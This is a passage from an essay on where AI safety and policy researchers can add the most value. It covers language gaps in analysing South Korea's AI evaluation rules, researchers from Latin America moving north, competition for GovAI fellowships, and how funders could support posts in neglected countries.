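Schwab and colleagues' findings on South Korea's evaluation duty are unclear because of a lack of language skills. One lawyer who knew Korean could probably have settled the question in a day.

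Personal fit can change, though, because it depends partly on where people could train. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes one common approach as fitting talented people from the region into existing institutions in the North. This can be a good choice for a young Peruvian researcher who wants a salary and experienced colleagues. But if every such researcher makes the same choice, nobody is left to advise the government in Lima or teach the next Peruvian student locally. This could help explain why, as Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority* argues, people from these regions remain underrepresented in AI policy discussions.

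Competition for jobs also affects how much one person adds. GovAI reported 18,000 applications for 2025 and either 74 or 81 fellows, depending on the page of its annual report. With at least 200 applications for each place, the person who just missed out was probably almost as good as the one who got in. The person who takes the place adds only the difference between them. A researcher who starts work that nobody else would have done adds all of its value, but may have no salary, colleagues or officials who read the results.

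Funders could improve those odds by paying for several posts in the same neglected country, so that the researchers have colleagues. They could also reserve places in existing programmes for people who intend to work outside the United States. They would need to share their plans with each other, or they might all see the same gap and send too many people to fill it.
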